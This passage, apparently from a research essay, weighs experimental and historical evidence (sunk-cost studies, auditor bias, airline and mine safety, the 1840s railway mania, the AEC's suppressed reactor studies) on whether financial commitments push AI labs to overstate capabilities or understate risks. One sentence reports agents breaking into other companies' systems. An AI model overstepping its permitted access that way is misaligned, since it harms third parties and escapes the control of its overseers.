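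Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions is weaker evidence for the sunk-cost effect. Students imagined that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. More than half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students that they had won a free choice between the trips, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. Those students had no sunk cost, so the higher price itself probably explains much of the first result. Arkes and Blumer used the same question to argue that economics courses don't prevent the sunk-cost effect, so that finding is doubtful too.

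### Responsibility for a failing investment

The psychologist Barry Staw asked in 1976 whether people stick with a bad investment because they chose it themselves. He had 240 undergraduates play a company's financial officer. Some decided which of two divisions should get $10 million, while others learned that another officer had decided. Everyone then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Staw found that people gave the most to a failing division when they had picked it themselves, a pattern researchers call "escalation of commitment".

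Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. These are the average amounts that participants gave to the division chosen earlier:

| | Participant made the earlier choice | Someone else made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The division did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
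| The division did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People favored their own earlier choice, by $2.47 million when it had done well and by $1.42 million when it had done badly. But they still cut its share after bad news, so unlike Staw's students, they did not escalate. If this applies to labs, it suggests that the executives who signed a computing contract will judge it more kindly than their successors would, but will still respond to evidence that it was a mistake.

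*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into the division that was doing better. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing, but this study left out that step. If defending a decision is what commits people to it, the omission matters, because lab executives defend their spending to investors and journalists all the time.

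Martens and Orzen (2021) tested the idea again in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants did react differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and when the news meant a financial loss. The effect of responsibility therefore seems to depend on details of the experiment that researchers don't yet fully understand.

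### Smaller effects with real costs

Results are weaker when people bear actual costs. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (2007), Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues built a computer game in which players dig for treasure on an island and can pay to move to another. A player who falls for the fallacy will stay longer on an island that cost more to reach. Friedman and his colleagues varied eleven features of the game and found a "surprisingly small" effect, which they described as "small and erratic" in an earlier version of the paper.

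Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski had 1,806 people buy a ticket to a paid task of counting zeros in a string of digits. A random draw after the purchase set the price at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Because buyers knew the possible prices in advance, they could not take a high price as a sign of a better task. Paying $2 more made people continue only 1.1 minutes longer, in a task that lasted about 14 minutes on average. The same researchers also changed how long YouTube viewers had to watch an advertisement before they could skip it. Across 11,328 videos, a longer wait did not make people watch more of the video, and more of them left before the video began.

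In a two-stage investment experiment, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020, *Sunk cost in investment decisions*) found that participants who had paid more at the start were less willing to continue, the opposite of what the sunk-cost fallacy predicts. Yet according to Białek and colleagues, the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions. Answers to such questions may therefore be a poor guide to what people do with their own money.

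A statistical review that pooled 98 measured effects found a clear sunk-cost effect overall. Its size depended on whether people were deciding to use something they had bought or to continue a project, and it faded with time for things they had bought. Reviews like this can overstate an effect if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect.

The sunk cost effect is probably real but often small, and it is a weak reason to expect a lab to keep building data centers it no longer needs. Most of these experiments also measured whether people stick with something they have paid for, whereas critics of the labs worry mainly about what labs say.

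### How a financial stake changes belief

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied belief directly by giving pairs of students the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had asked for $100,000. One student, chosen at random, played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver he was suing. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a close guess. Neither had anything to gain from a biased guess, yet the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the drivers'.

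In a follow-up with 94 pairs, half the students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and half learned it afterwards. The two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500 in the first group and $7,000 in the second. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Much of the bias seems to arise while people read the evidence. A lab's safety testers are in the same position as the first group, because they know before any results arrive that their employer wants to sell the model.

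Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described similar results for auditors in 2002. They gave students identical information about a company for sale and assigned some to be auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. When they later offered the students a reward for matching the valuation of impartial experts, the seller's auditors still gave figures about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors did.

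They also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. They asked half to imagine that they had been hired by the company under audit, and the other half to imagine that they had been hired by an outside firm doing business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, although the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. In a 2010 paper, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman compared what participants said publicly with what they estimated privately. The two were so similar that the researchers concluded participants believed their own biased assessments.

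These experiments support the suspicion about labs better than the sunk-cost studies do, because they show that having a stake changes how people read evidence. But the participants had not spent anything. An employee whose shares will rise if a model succeeds has the same kind of stake, even at a lab with no computing contracts. Contracts may enlarge the stake by putting the company's survival at risk, but none of these experiments tested whether a larger stake produces a larger bias.

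### Sincere and deliberate misstatement

A misstatement is deliberate if the speaker knows it is false or misleading, and sincere if the speaker believes it. Suppose a lab sets a capability threshold of 70 on a test of dangerous abilities, and five versions of the test give scores of 62, 66, 69, 73 and 75. The average is 69, just below the threshold. But one could also argue for relying on the two highest scores, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as confusing instructions.

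One tester, who wants the launch to go ahead, considers both methods and honestly finds averaging more convincing. Another thinks the model is over the threshold but reports the average anyway. Both write 69 in the system card. A reader who sees only that number can't tell which tester wrote it, and the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

Private records can sometimes distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere belief. If the second tester told a colleague that the model was over the threshold, the message would show that the misreporting was deliberate. An investigator could also compare a lab's public forecasts with the ones it uses for its own planning. If a lab predicts rapid growth and signs a take-or-pay contract it could afford only with that growth, it probably believes its prediction. Large commitments are therefore some evidence against deliberate exaggeration, although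 they don't make the prediction more accurate.

The distinction also affects which remedies work. Punishing lies may deter the second tester, but the first doesn't think they are lying. Having someone without a stake choose the scoring method before the results come in would help in both cases.

Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues assigned the roles at random, so they could conclude that the stake caused the bias. But people choose to work at AI labs, and those who expect the technology to succeed are more likely to apply, stay and become leaders, so their optimism may have come before any stake in the company.

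### From students to boardrooms

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers making decisions that cost them a few dollars at most. A lab's board has expert staff, lawyers, months to decide and billions of dollars at risk. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the effect of responsibility with real consequences. Some researchers do recruit professionals. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one have different effects on later persistence.

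Staw and Ha Hoang tested for this bias in professional basketball, where teams spend real money. They found in 1995 that American teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for how well they played. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber reexamined the question in 1999 with better controls and found that the effect was weaker but still present. Basketball teams have expert staff, detailed statistics and strong rivals, so these evidently don't remove the bias completely.

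Organizations can also make a bias worse. If an engineer, a manager, a vice president and a chief executive each round a forecast up by 5%, the published figure will be about 22% too high. People's roles can also affect their decisions. J. Scott Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise in which groups managed a company that sold a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups was willing to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described the decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. The groups were protecting future sales, so this is evidence about commercial pressure in general more than about sunk costs.

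By contrast, *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) found that past spending influenced people less when continuing would hurt someone else. The harm from a lab continuing may be easier to ignore because it is uncertain and the victims are unknown.

Companies could try to correct for these biases, but the evidence for some popular remedies is weak. One is to make managers answer for how they reached a decision as well as for its outcome. In 2021, researchers repeated an experiment on this remedy, first following the original closely and then using a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues had more success asking students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. The share of pairs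 that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A lab could ask its testers to do the same before they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

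## Studies of financial pressure and safety in other industries

Economists can't put companies into debt to see whether they become careless, so they have compared the finances of thousands of companies with their accident records and accounts. Most of these studies link financial pressure to somewhat worse safety, but their findings conflict on large companies, booms and stock market listings.

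### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) from the previous year, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain a low margin. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan weather and the general improvement in safety over time.

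An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Well-managed airlines might both earn more and have fewer accidents, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with itself over time, and the link became stronger. But her main estimate was only borderline statistically significant, and she found no clear effect for the largest airlines. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the US aviation regulator may watch them more closely. The leading AI labs are also large, but no regulator inspects them that closely.

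Being close to a profit target may also affect safety more than having low profits. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he found accidents most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the goal. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to trade safety for the target.

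### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Rose's average airline had a fatal accident only about once every six years. Workplace injuries are much more common, and US law requires employers to keep a log of them, so economists can study many more companies. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work.

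Injuries followed debt and did not precede it, so accidents probably didn't cause the borrowing. But something else, such as a change in how the company operates, could have raised both. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this result is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore examined three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 law let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave some companies a windfall.
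- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with large debts about to fall due suddenly had to find the money.
- As the price of oil swung between 2002 and 2009, oil companies had more or less cash for their other businesses.

Each time, injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it, relative to similar workplaces. The results imply that an increase in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Each test has flaws. Only 19 oil companies were involved, and the companies that the credit crisis hit hardest already differed from the rest. But the three events affected different companies, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results.

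Shareholders didn't gain from this neglect. A company with an injury rate one standard deviation higher was worth 6.1% less the following year. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. Both reasons also apply to safety research at AI labs.

In an earlier study (2003), Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Their sample was small, and they counted inspectors' citations, whereas Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries.

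When a company breaks a restriction in its loan agreement, its lenders gain more power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the lenders' pressure to cut costs then makes workplaces less safe.

Safety can also worsen when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines as world metal prices changed. A high price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of stopped production more expensive. On balance, price rises substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules. Events that gave mines more cash without raising the value of their output reduced injuries. An AI lab that postpones a launch also gives up more revenue when demand is high, so a rushed release during a boom doesn't show that the lab is short of money.

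### Straining to meet a forecast

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and investors punish companies that fall short. eBay's share price dropped 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast. A company that exactly meets or narrowly beats its forecast is therefore more likely than others to have strained to reach it. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at such companies with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably.

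*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies that only just met earnings expectations had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies. Among these companies, injuries were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The difference was smaller in industries with strong unions and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. It was also smaller at companies with many government contracts, because governments often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records.

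The main weakness is that the companies that just meet their forecasts aren't a random sample. Managers who always chase targets may run harsher workplaces every year, whatever the forecast. But some of these companies will have met their forecasts by luck, which would make the true effect of straining to meet them larger than 12%.

In a survey published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 US finance executives what they would do to reach an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. They were much less willing to say they would adjust the accounts. Only about one in ten of the executives invited took part, and the questions were hypothetical, but executives have little reason to make themselves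 sound more shortsighted than they are.

A private lab has no quarterly analyst forecasts to meet, though it may have promised investors a revenue figure or a launch date. Analysts will publish such forecasts once it goes public.

### Safety after a stock market listing

The broadest evidence suggests that listed companies are safer than private ones. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) compared injuries at listed US companies with those at similar private ones. Average injury rates, adjusted for hours worked, were 8.4 for listed companies and 9.1 for private ones, according to the paper's online appendix. The gap widened to 1.35 when the researchers compared workplaces in the same industry, state and year, and was between 1.35 and 1.83 when they compared the same workplace under listed and private ownership. In the same data, companies with more debt had more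 injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw also found.

Liang and her colleagues attribute the difference to scrutiny. Newspapers write more about safety at listed companies, and regulators make more unscheduled inspections there and impose larger fines. When a local newspaper closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. In *Building a safer future?*, Qi accepts that markets can push listed companies toward short-term thinking, but argues that public attention offsets this pressure.

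Studies of coal mines point the other way. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) traced 4,257 US mines through changes of ownership. Mines that came under publicly listed ownership produced 13% more coal per hour of work. Violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths also rose sharply. These changes occurred only in years when coal prices were falling and managers had poor results to explain to shareholders.

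In *Production and Externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2026) suggest that mines become less safe under public ownership because scattered shareholders, who can't easily watch a manager, pay bonuses for output instead, which leads the manager to drive the mine too hard. In their data, moving from private to public ownership raised a mine's production by 11% and its safety violations by 33%. The increases were smaller where the company had an independent board, miners had a union or regulators enforced the rules strictly. Chen and Wittry also studied two large investment funds, known for supervising managers closely, that for political reasons had to sell their shares in producers of coal for power stations. Production and violations rose at those producers but not at producers of coal for steelmaking, whose shares the funds could keep.

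Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after investment firms bought listed companies and took them private. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. Buyouts usually add debt, which should have made safety worse. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure. The new owners may also manage better.

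These findings could be consistent if scrutiny works best on harms that people notice. Reporters and inspectors can see that workers at a factory often get hurt, but a mine with a badly supported roof may look productive for years. If so, a stock market listing would make a lab more careful about everyday faults and less careful about rare disasters. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Coal mining differs from other industries in many ways, and only 68 of the 1,411 mine owners in Gilje and Wittry's study were ever listed.

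Going public may also add less scrutiny for the leading labs than for an ordinary company, because journalists already follow them closely. The contents of the required reports could matter more than the extra attention. A 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, cited by Gilje and Wittry, examined a US law that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. Safety at their mines improved and productivity fell, even though the regulator was already publishing the same records.

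### Flattering accounts before a share sale

Companies have a reason to look their best when they sell shares. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T.J. Wong tested whether this affects their accounts, using more than 1,600 US companies that went public between 1980 and 1992. They measured accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash. For example, a company that sells $100 million of goods on credit counts $94 million if it expects 6% of that to go unpaid. Lowering the estimate to 2% raises its profit by $4 million without bringing in any extra cash.

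Some accruals are normal for a growing company, so the researchers estimated how much each company's accruals exceeded what its sales and equipment would predict. In the three years after the companies went public, shares in the 25% with the highest excess returned about 20 percentage points less than shares in the 25% with the lowest. The researchers found a similar pattern in a companion study of companies already on the stock market that sold more shares. If investors had seen through the accounts, as they do in Stein's model of inflated earnings, these lower returns should not have occurred.

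The excess is only an estimate of manipulation. A company that has just raised money may buy inventory and give customers more credit, which raises accruals without any manipulation. Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar made this objection in 2008, and found that British companies reported more cautiously when they went public, probably because of auditors, regulators and the threat of lawsuits. Both studies concern audited figures. No auditor checks a lab's forecast of what its models will do in two years, and readers can't compare the forecast with cash in the bank.

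### Measuring talk about AI

AI washing means overstating to investors or customers how much or how well a product uses AI, and US regulators have penalized some companies for it. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) tried to measure it from 2018 to mid-2025 among about 2,300 companies on China's stock exchanges.

The study scored each company on talk and on investment. The talk score starts with how often a company's reports and presentations use 142 AI-related terms. An AI model then compares the pictures in the company's slides with the text beside them and rates the exaggeration from 0 to 1. Specific performance figures rate near 0, while stock images with grand claims rate near 1. The talk score is the word frequency multiplied by one plus the exaggeration rating. A company with a word frequency of 10 would score 11 if its exaggeration rating were 0.1 and 19 if it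 were 0.9.

The investment score combines the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data relative to its revenue, and the share of its pay that goes to technical staff. These measure general technical effort more than AI specifically. Wen and Guo flag a company for AI washing if its talk ranks in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next year ranks in the bottom half.

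The researchers flagged 12.4% of their quarterly records. This doesn't show that AI washing is common, because they would have flagged about 15% (30% × 50%) by chance if talk and investment were unrelated.

A more informative test is whether investment follows talk. Companies that talk more about AI invest somewhat more than others, but when a company starts talking more, its investment doesn't rise over the following year. Among companies likely to have trouble raising money, it falls slightly. This result is the closest to the suspicion about labs, since it connects a need for money with empty talk. The effect is tiny, at most about 2% of a standard deviation. The index Wen and Guo used to identify these companies also relies on size and age, so the result may only reflect how small, young companies behave.

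Share prices rose by about 1.3% more in the days around an earnings announcement for each standard deviation of extra talk. Over 180 days, extra talk brought no gain, and among flagged companies each standard deviation of it went with returns about 7 percentage points lower. Wen and Guo interpret this as investors discovering the truth. Short-term funds bought shares in companies that talked a lot, while long-term funds sold the flagged ones.

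However, the flag depends on what a company invests during the following year, which includes those 180 days. A failing company's shares will fall while it cuts investment, even if it described its plans honestly. The companies that Wen and Guo flagged had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse during earlier crazes, so habit may explain more of their behavior than any current need for money.

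Wen and Guo describe a similar study of US listed companies, published by Li in 2025. Li found that companies' past talk about AI barely predicted their later investment in AI staff. Talk lifted share prices at first, but only investment was associated with higher returns over the next 180 trading days.

We can learn little about AI labs from either study. Wen and Guo left out software companies because AI may be their main business. OpenAI clearly uses AI, and a lab can spend billions of dollars on research and still exaggerate what its models can do.

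### From common injuries to rare disasters

The safety studies rely on counting many accidents. Suppose ten labs each have one serious accident per decade, and financial pressure raises the rate by 12%, as in Caskey and Ozel's study. A researcher comparing labs with and without that pressure would need about 1,250 accidents to distinguish the effect from chance. At roughly one accident a year across the ten labs, this would take more than a thousand years. A lack of statistical evidence that financial pressure makes labs dangerous is therefore not reassuring.

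Researchers could count near misses instead, but companies don't report all of them. Rose also examined airline "incidents", hazards that don't end in serious harm, which were almost thirty times as common as accidents. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer of them when profits were higher, as expected, but large airlines reported more. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. International flights had almost none on record, probably because the regulator found it harder to notice unreported ones. Similarly, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure that its agents had broken into other companies' systems doesn't show that OpenAI is more dangerous than a lab that has disclosed nothing.

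The size of the effects may not carry over to AI labs either. An injured employee costs the employer compensation and lost work, and Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between financial pressure and injuries where those costs were higher. A lab might pay for only a fraction of the damage from a severe AI accident, so it would have less reason to avoid cutting safety when money is short. On the other hand, a catastrophe could destroy the lab, a risk that employers don't face from a typical workplace injury.

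The coal studies offer a more practical approach because they count safety violations, which are much more common than deaths. Researchers could count how often a lab skips a test that its safety framework requires or misses a reporting deadline. But unlike mine owners, who can't change the rules that government inspectors enforce, a lab writes most of its own rules. Under pressure, it can loosen a rule instead of breaking it, which would lower the count of violations.

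## Safety and growth claims in the railway, nuclear and telecom booms

Statistics on injuries and company accounts show how companies under pressure behave on average, but not what managers knew when they made a particular claim. Historians can sometimes find out, because private letters and internal reports often become public decades later. British railways in the 1840s, US nuclear power in the 1960s and US telecoms in the 1990s all needed very large fixed investments, and all depended on people who could not easily check the builders' claims.

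### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,500 miles of railway in service in 1845 and 6,600 in 1850. Promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and they raised almost all their money from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was £50 million, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The paper estimates that railway laborers outnumbered the British Army two to one that year.

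Promoters had to defend a business plan before a parliamentary committee, where opponents could challenge it. This check didn't keep the plans realistic. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, compared the forecasts with the results:

| | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical new line, cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Typical new line, yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
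| East Anglian Railway, cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| East Anglian Railway, yearly revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 |

Under the forecasts, a typical railway line would take in 10% of its cost each year. Based on the midpoints of Odlyzko's ranges, it actually took in about 3.6%, before paying for fuel and staff. An index of railway share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

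Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures already showed there would not be enough traffic, and that investors ignored them in a "collective hallucination". *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) found that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. Allowing for short-term growth, they valued railways much as they valued other companies. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner) used investor records and found few naive investors. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, which suggests that many insiders believed their own forecasts.

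Investors in the railway boom of the 1840s could know that promoters exaggerated and still expect to profit. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway boom in the 1830s that was also wildly speculative but made money for investors. A reviewer wrote in 1841 that promoters would have built less than a tenth of those earlier railways if they had published honest estimates.

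The specialist press was little help in judging promoters' claims. More than two dozen railway periodicals were in print in the autumn of 1845, and advertising from promoters paid for many of them. The editor of the *Railway Record*, one of the most respected of these periodicals, went to court to collect £12.50 from a promoter. The promoter had written a favorable story about his own railway, and the paper had printed it as if its staff had written it.

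Railway construction continued after investors lost their enthusiasm. In 1850 Parliament approved only eight miles of new railway, but spending was still higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. This can be a sound decision rather than an example of the sunk-cost fallacy. If a line has already cost £900,000 and needs another £100,000 to earn £20,000 a year after running costs, finishing it brings a 20% annual return on the additional £100,000.

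Railway companies also produced false accounts after investors had committed much of the money. George Hudson, the "Railway King", ran several of the largest companies. At a shareholders' meeting in February 1849, a stockbroker asked why one of Hudson's companies had bought shares from him at an inflated price. Shareholders' committees investigated and found that he had falsified accounts and taken money from his companies.

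Other companies made their results look better without necessarily breaking any rule. Shares in a new branch usually earned no dividend until the whole branch was open. Suppose a railway has 150 miles of finished line and has opened 100 miles of an unfinished branch. Each mile cost £35,000 and makes a yearly profit of £700. The company can divide the profit from all 250 miles among shareholders in the finished line, who receive 3.3%, although the return on the 250 miles is 2%. Shareholders sometimes approved such arrangements openly because they expected the branch to pay for itself later.

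Odlyzko concludes that the disaster came from building too many railway lines based on optimistic forecasts, and that misleading accounts hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. He considers Hudson a convenient scapegoat.

Railways began to employ professional accountants as auditors, but Parliament did not require railways to publish their accounts in a standard form until 1868. By then Britain had been through another railway boom, which *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) attributes partly to opaque accounts and looser regulation.

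### Reactors sold at a loss

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the early 1960s, the power companies it hoped to persuade were cautious because they could generate electricity more cheaply from coal and nobody had run a large reactor for long.

General Electric tried to win utilities over with a low price. In 1963 it agreed to build a complete power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could beat coal, as Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the AEC's successor. The buyer published calculations in which the reactor was cheaper than coal, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told President Johnson that the deal was an "economic breakthrough". Westinghouse, the other leading manufacturer, copied the offer. The two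 companies sold twelve plants this way over the next three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Philip Sporn, a former power company president, warned Congress that the price reflected fierce competition and guesses about cost, not experience. Power companies ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they ordered. By then the manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices for whole plants. The think tank AIER (2026) points out that the risk of higher costs passed to the plants' owners and their customers.

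In their 1978 book *Light Water*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argued that reactor manufacturers, power companies and officials had mistaken one another's optimism for evidence. Power companies placed orders because manufacturers offered low prices, and everyone else took those orders as evidence that the prices were realistic. Almost nobody had actual costs to compare them with.

Power companies also ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had approved the construction of 38 larger plants. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, according to a short history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates US reactors.

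### The unpublished accident study

Companies would not build reactors unless the government helped to insure them. A 1957 law provided up to $560 million for the victims of an accident, most of it from the government. Before Congress passed the law, the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory how bad an accident could be. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage, but thought such an accident was extremely unlikely.

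The law covered only plants licensed by August 1967. In 1964, as Congress prepared to consider an extension, a congressman asked the AEC to update the study. The Brookhaven scientists assumed a meltdown in a much larger reactor, with every safety system failing and a large hole in the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor. They produced one estimate of 45,000 deaths. They soon decided to leave out casualties because the figures were so uncertain and would provoke an emotional reaction, but they estimated the damage at $17 billion.

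AEC officials hoped to balance these figures with a low probability. A contractor examined records covering 1,500 reactor-years, meaning one reactor running for 1,500 years or 100 reactors running for 15. The contractor could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the chance were that high, 1,500 reactor-years would still pass without a catastrophe about 5% of the time:

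(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

The contractor believed the real chance of a catastrophe was smaller but had too little data to prove it. At one in 500 per reactor per year, a country with 100 reactors could expect a catastrophe every five years.

The AEC now needed Congress to believe that an accident could be bad enough to require government insurance, and it needed the public to accept reactors near their homes. The Brookhaven figures would help with Congress but alarm the public. If the scientists instead assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage would be so small that the insurance would look unnecessary.

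Officials showed drafts to a nuclear industry committee, which urged them not to publish. John Palfrey, one of the AEC's five commissioners, at first disagreed. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on the public but too large for reactor companies to bear. In June 1965 Seaborg sent Congress a short letter. He wrote, without giving figures, that major accidents now seemed even less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study.

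The AEC then hid its work on the update. A commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to report it. When David Pesonen, an opponent of nuclear power, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study in a magazine article. The coal industry had the money and the motive to challenge the AEC on reactor safety, but it had informally agreed not to if the AEC stopped attacking coal over air pollution. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the update came out only in 1973, after a freedom-of-information request.

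Walker thinks the AEC deprived scientists of little by suppressing the results, because everyone already knew that a larger reactor could do more damage if all its safety systems failed. But he calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised".

The AEC had no loans to repay and made this decision before the rush of reactor orders in 1966 and 1967, so unrecoverable spending explains little of it. Congress had told the AEC to promote the nuclear industry, and AEC officials feared that the figures would stop the industry from growing.

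### Emergency cooling

Just after a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in its fuel still produces about 7% of the heat the reactor made while running. If the cooling water escapes through a broken pipe, that heat is enough to melt the core. Experts expected the containment building of a smaller reactor to hold even if the core melted, but by 1966 they had realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through. The public's safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which would flood the core with water before it melted. Nobody had tested one in a working reactor during such an accident.

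The AEC planned to do so in a special test reactor in Idaho. In 1967 the contractor expected to begin tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC was forecasting late 1974. Poor management, a redesign and stricter building standards caused delays. The AEC also cut spending on safety research for ordinary reactors from more than $30 million a year to about $23 million, partly to pay for work on a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used.

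The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) assurances that reactors were safe made safety research harder to fund. Federal budget officials asked why they should spend more on it when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. Manufacturers declined to pay for much more of it because they considered their designs safe enough.

In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. Meanwhile, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed.

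The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. More than fifty plant applications were under review, and some regions were short of electricity. The committee was demanding faster licensing, while Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the new type of reactor. Two committee members heard about the problem when they visited the test site, and the *Washington Post* reported it in May 1971.

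In June the AEC issued temporary rules before its own experts had finished their review. The rules limited the temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident to 2,300°F, which would force some plants to run below full power. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons and that its secrecy helped its critics.

This episode is better evidence that commitments can distort safety claims, because by 1971 delay threatened dozens of plants that companies had already ordered or begun to build. But the AEC also wanted to protect its new reactor program, and its technical staff had honest reasons for confidence. Water could bypass the core more easily in the test model than in a real reactor, because the model had one cooling loop instead of two to four, and other tests had gone as predicted.

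### Hearings, and the end of the AEC

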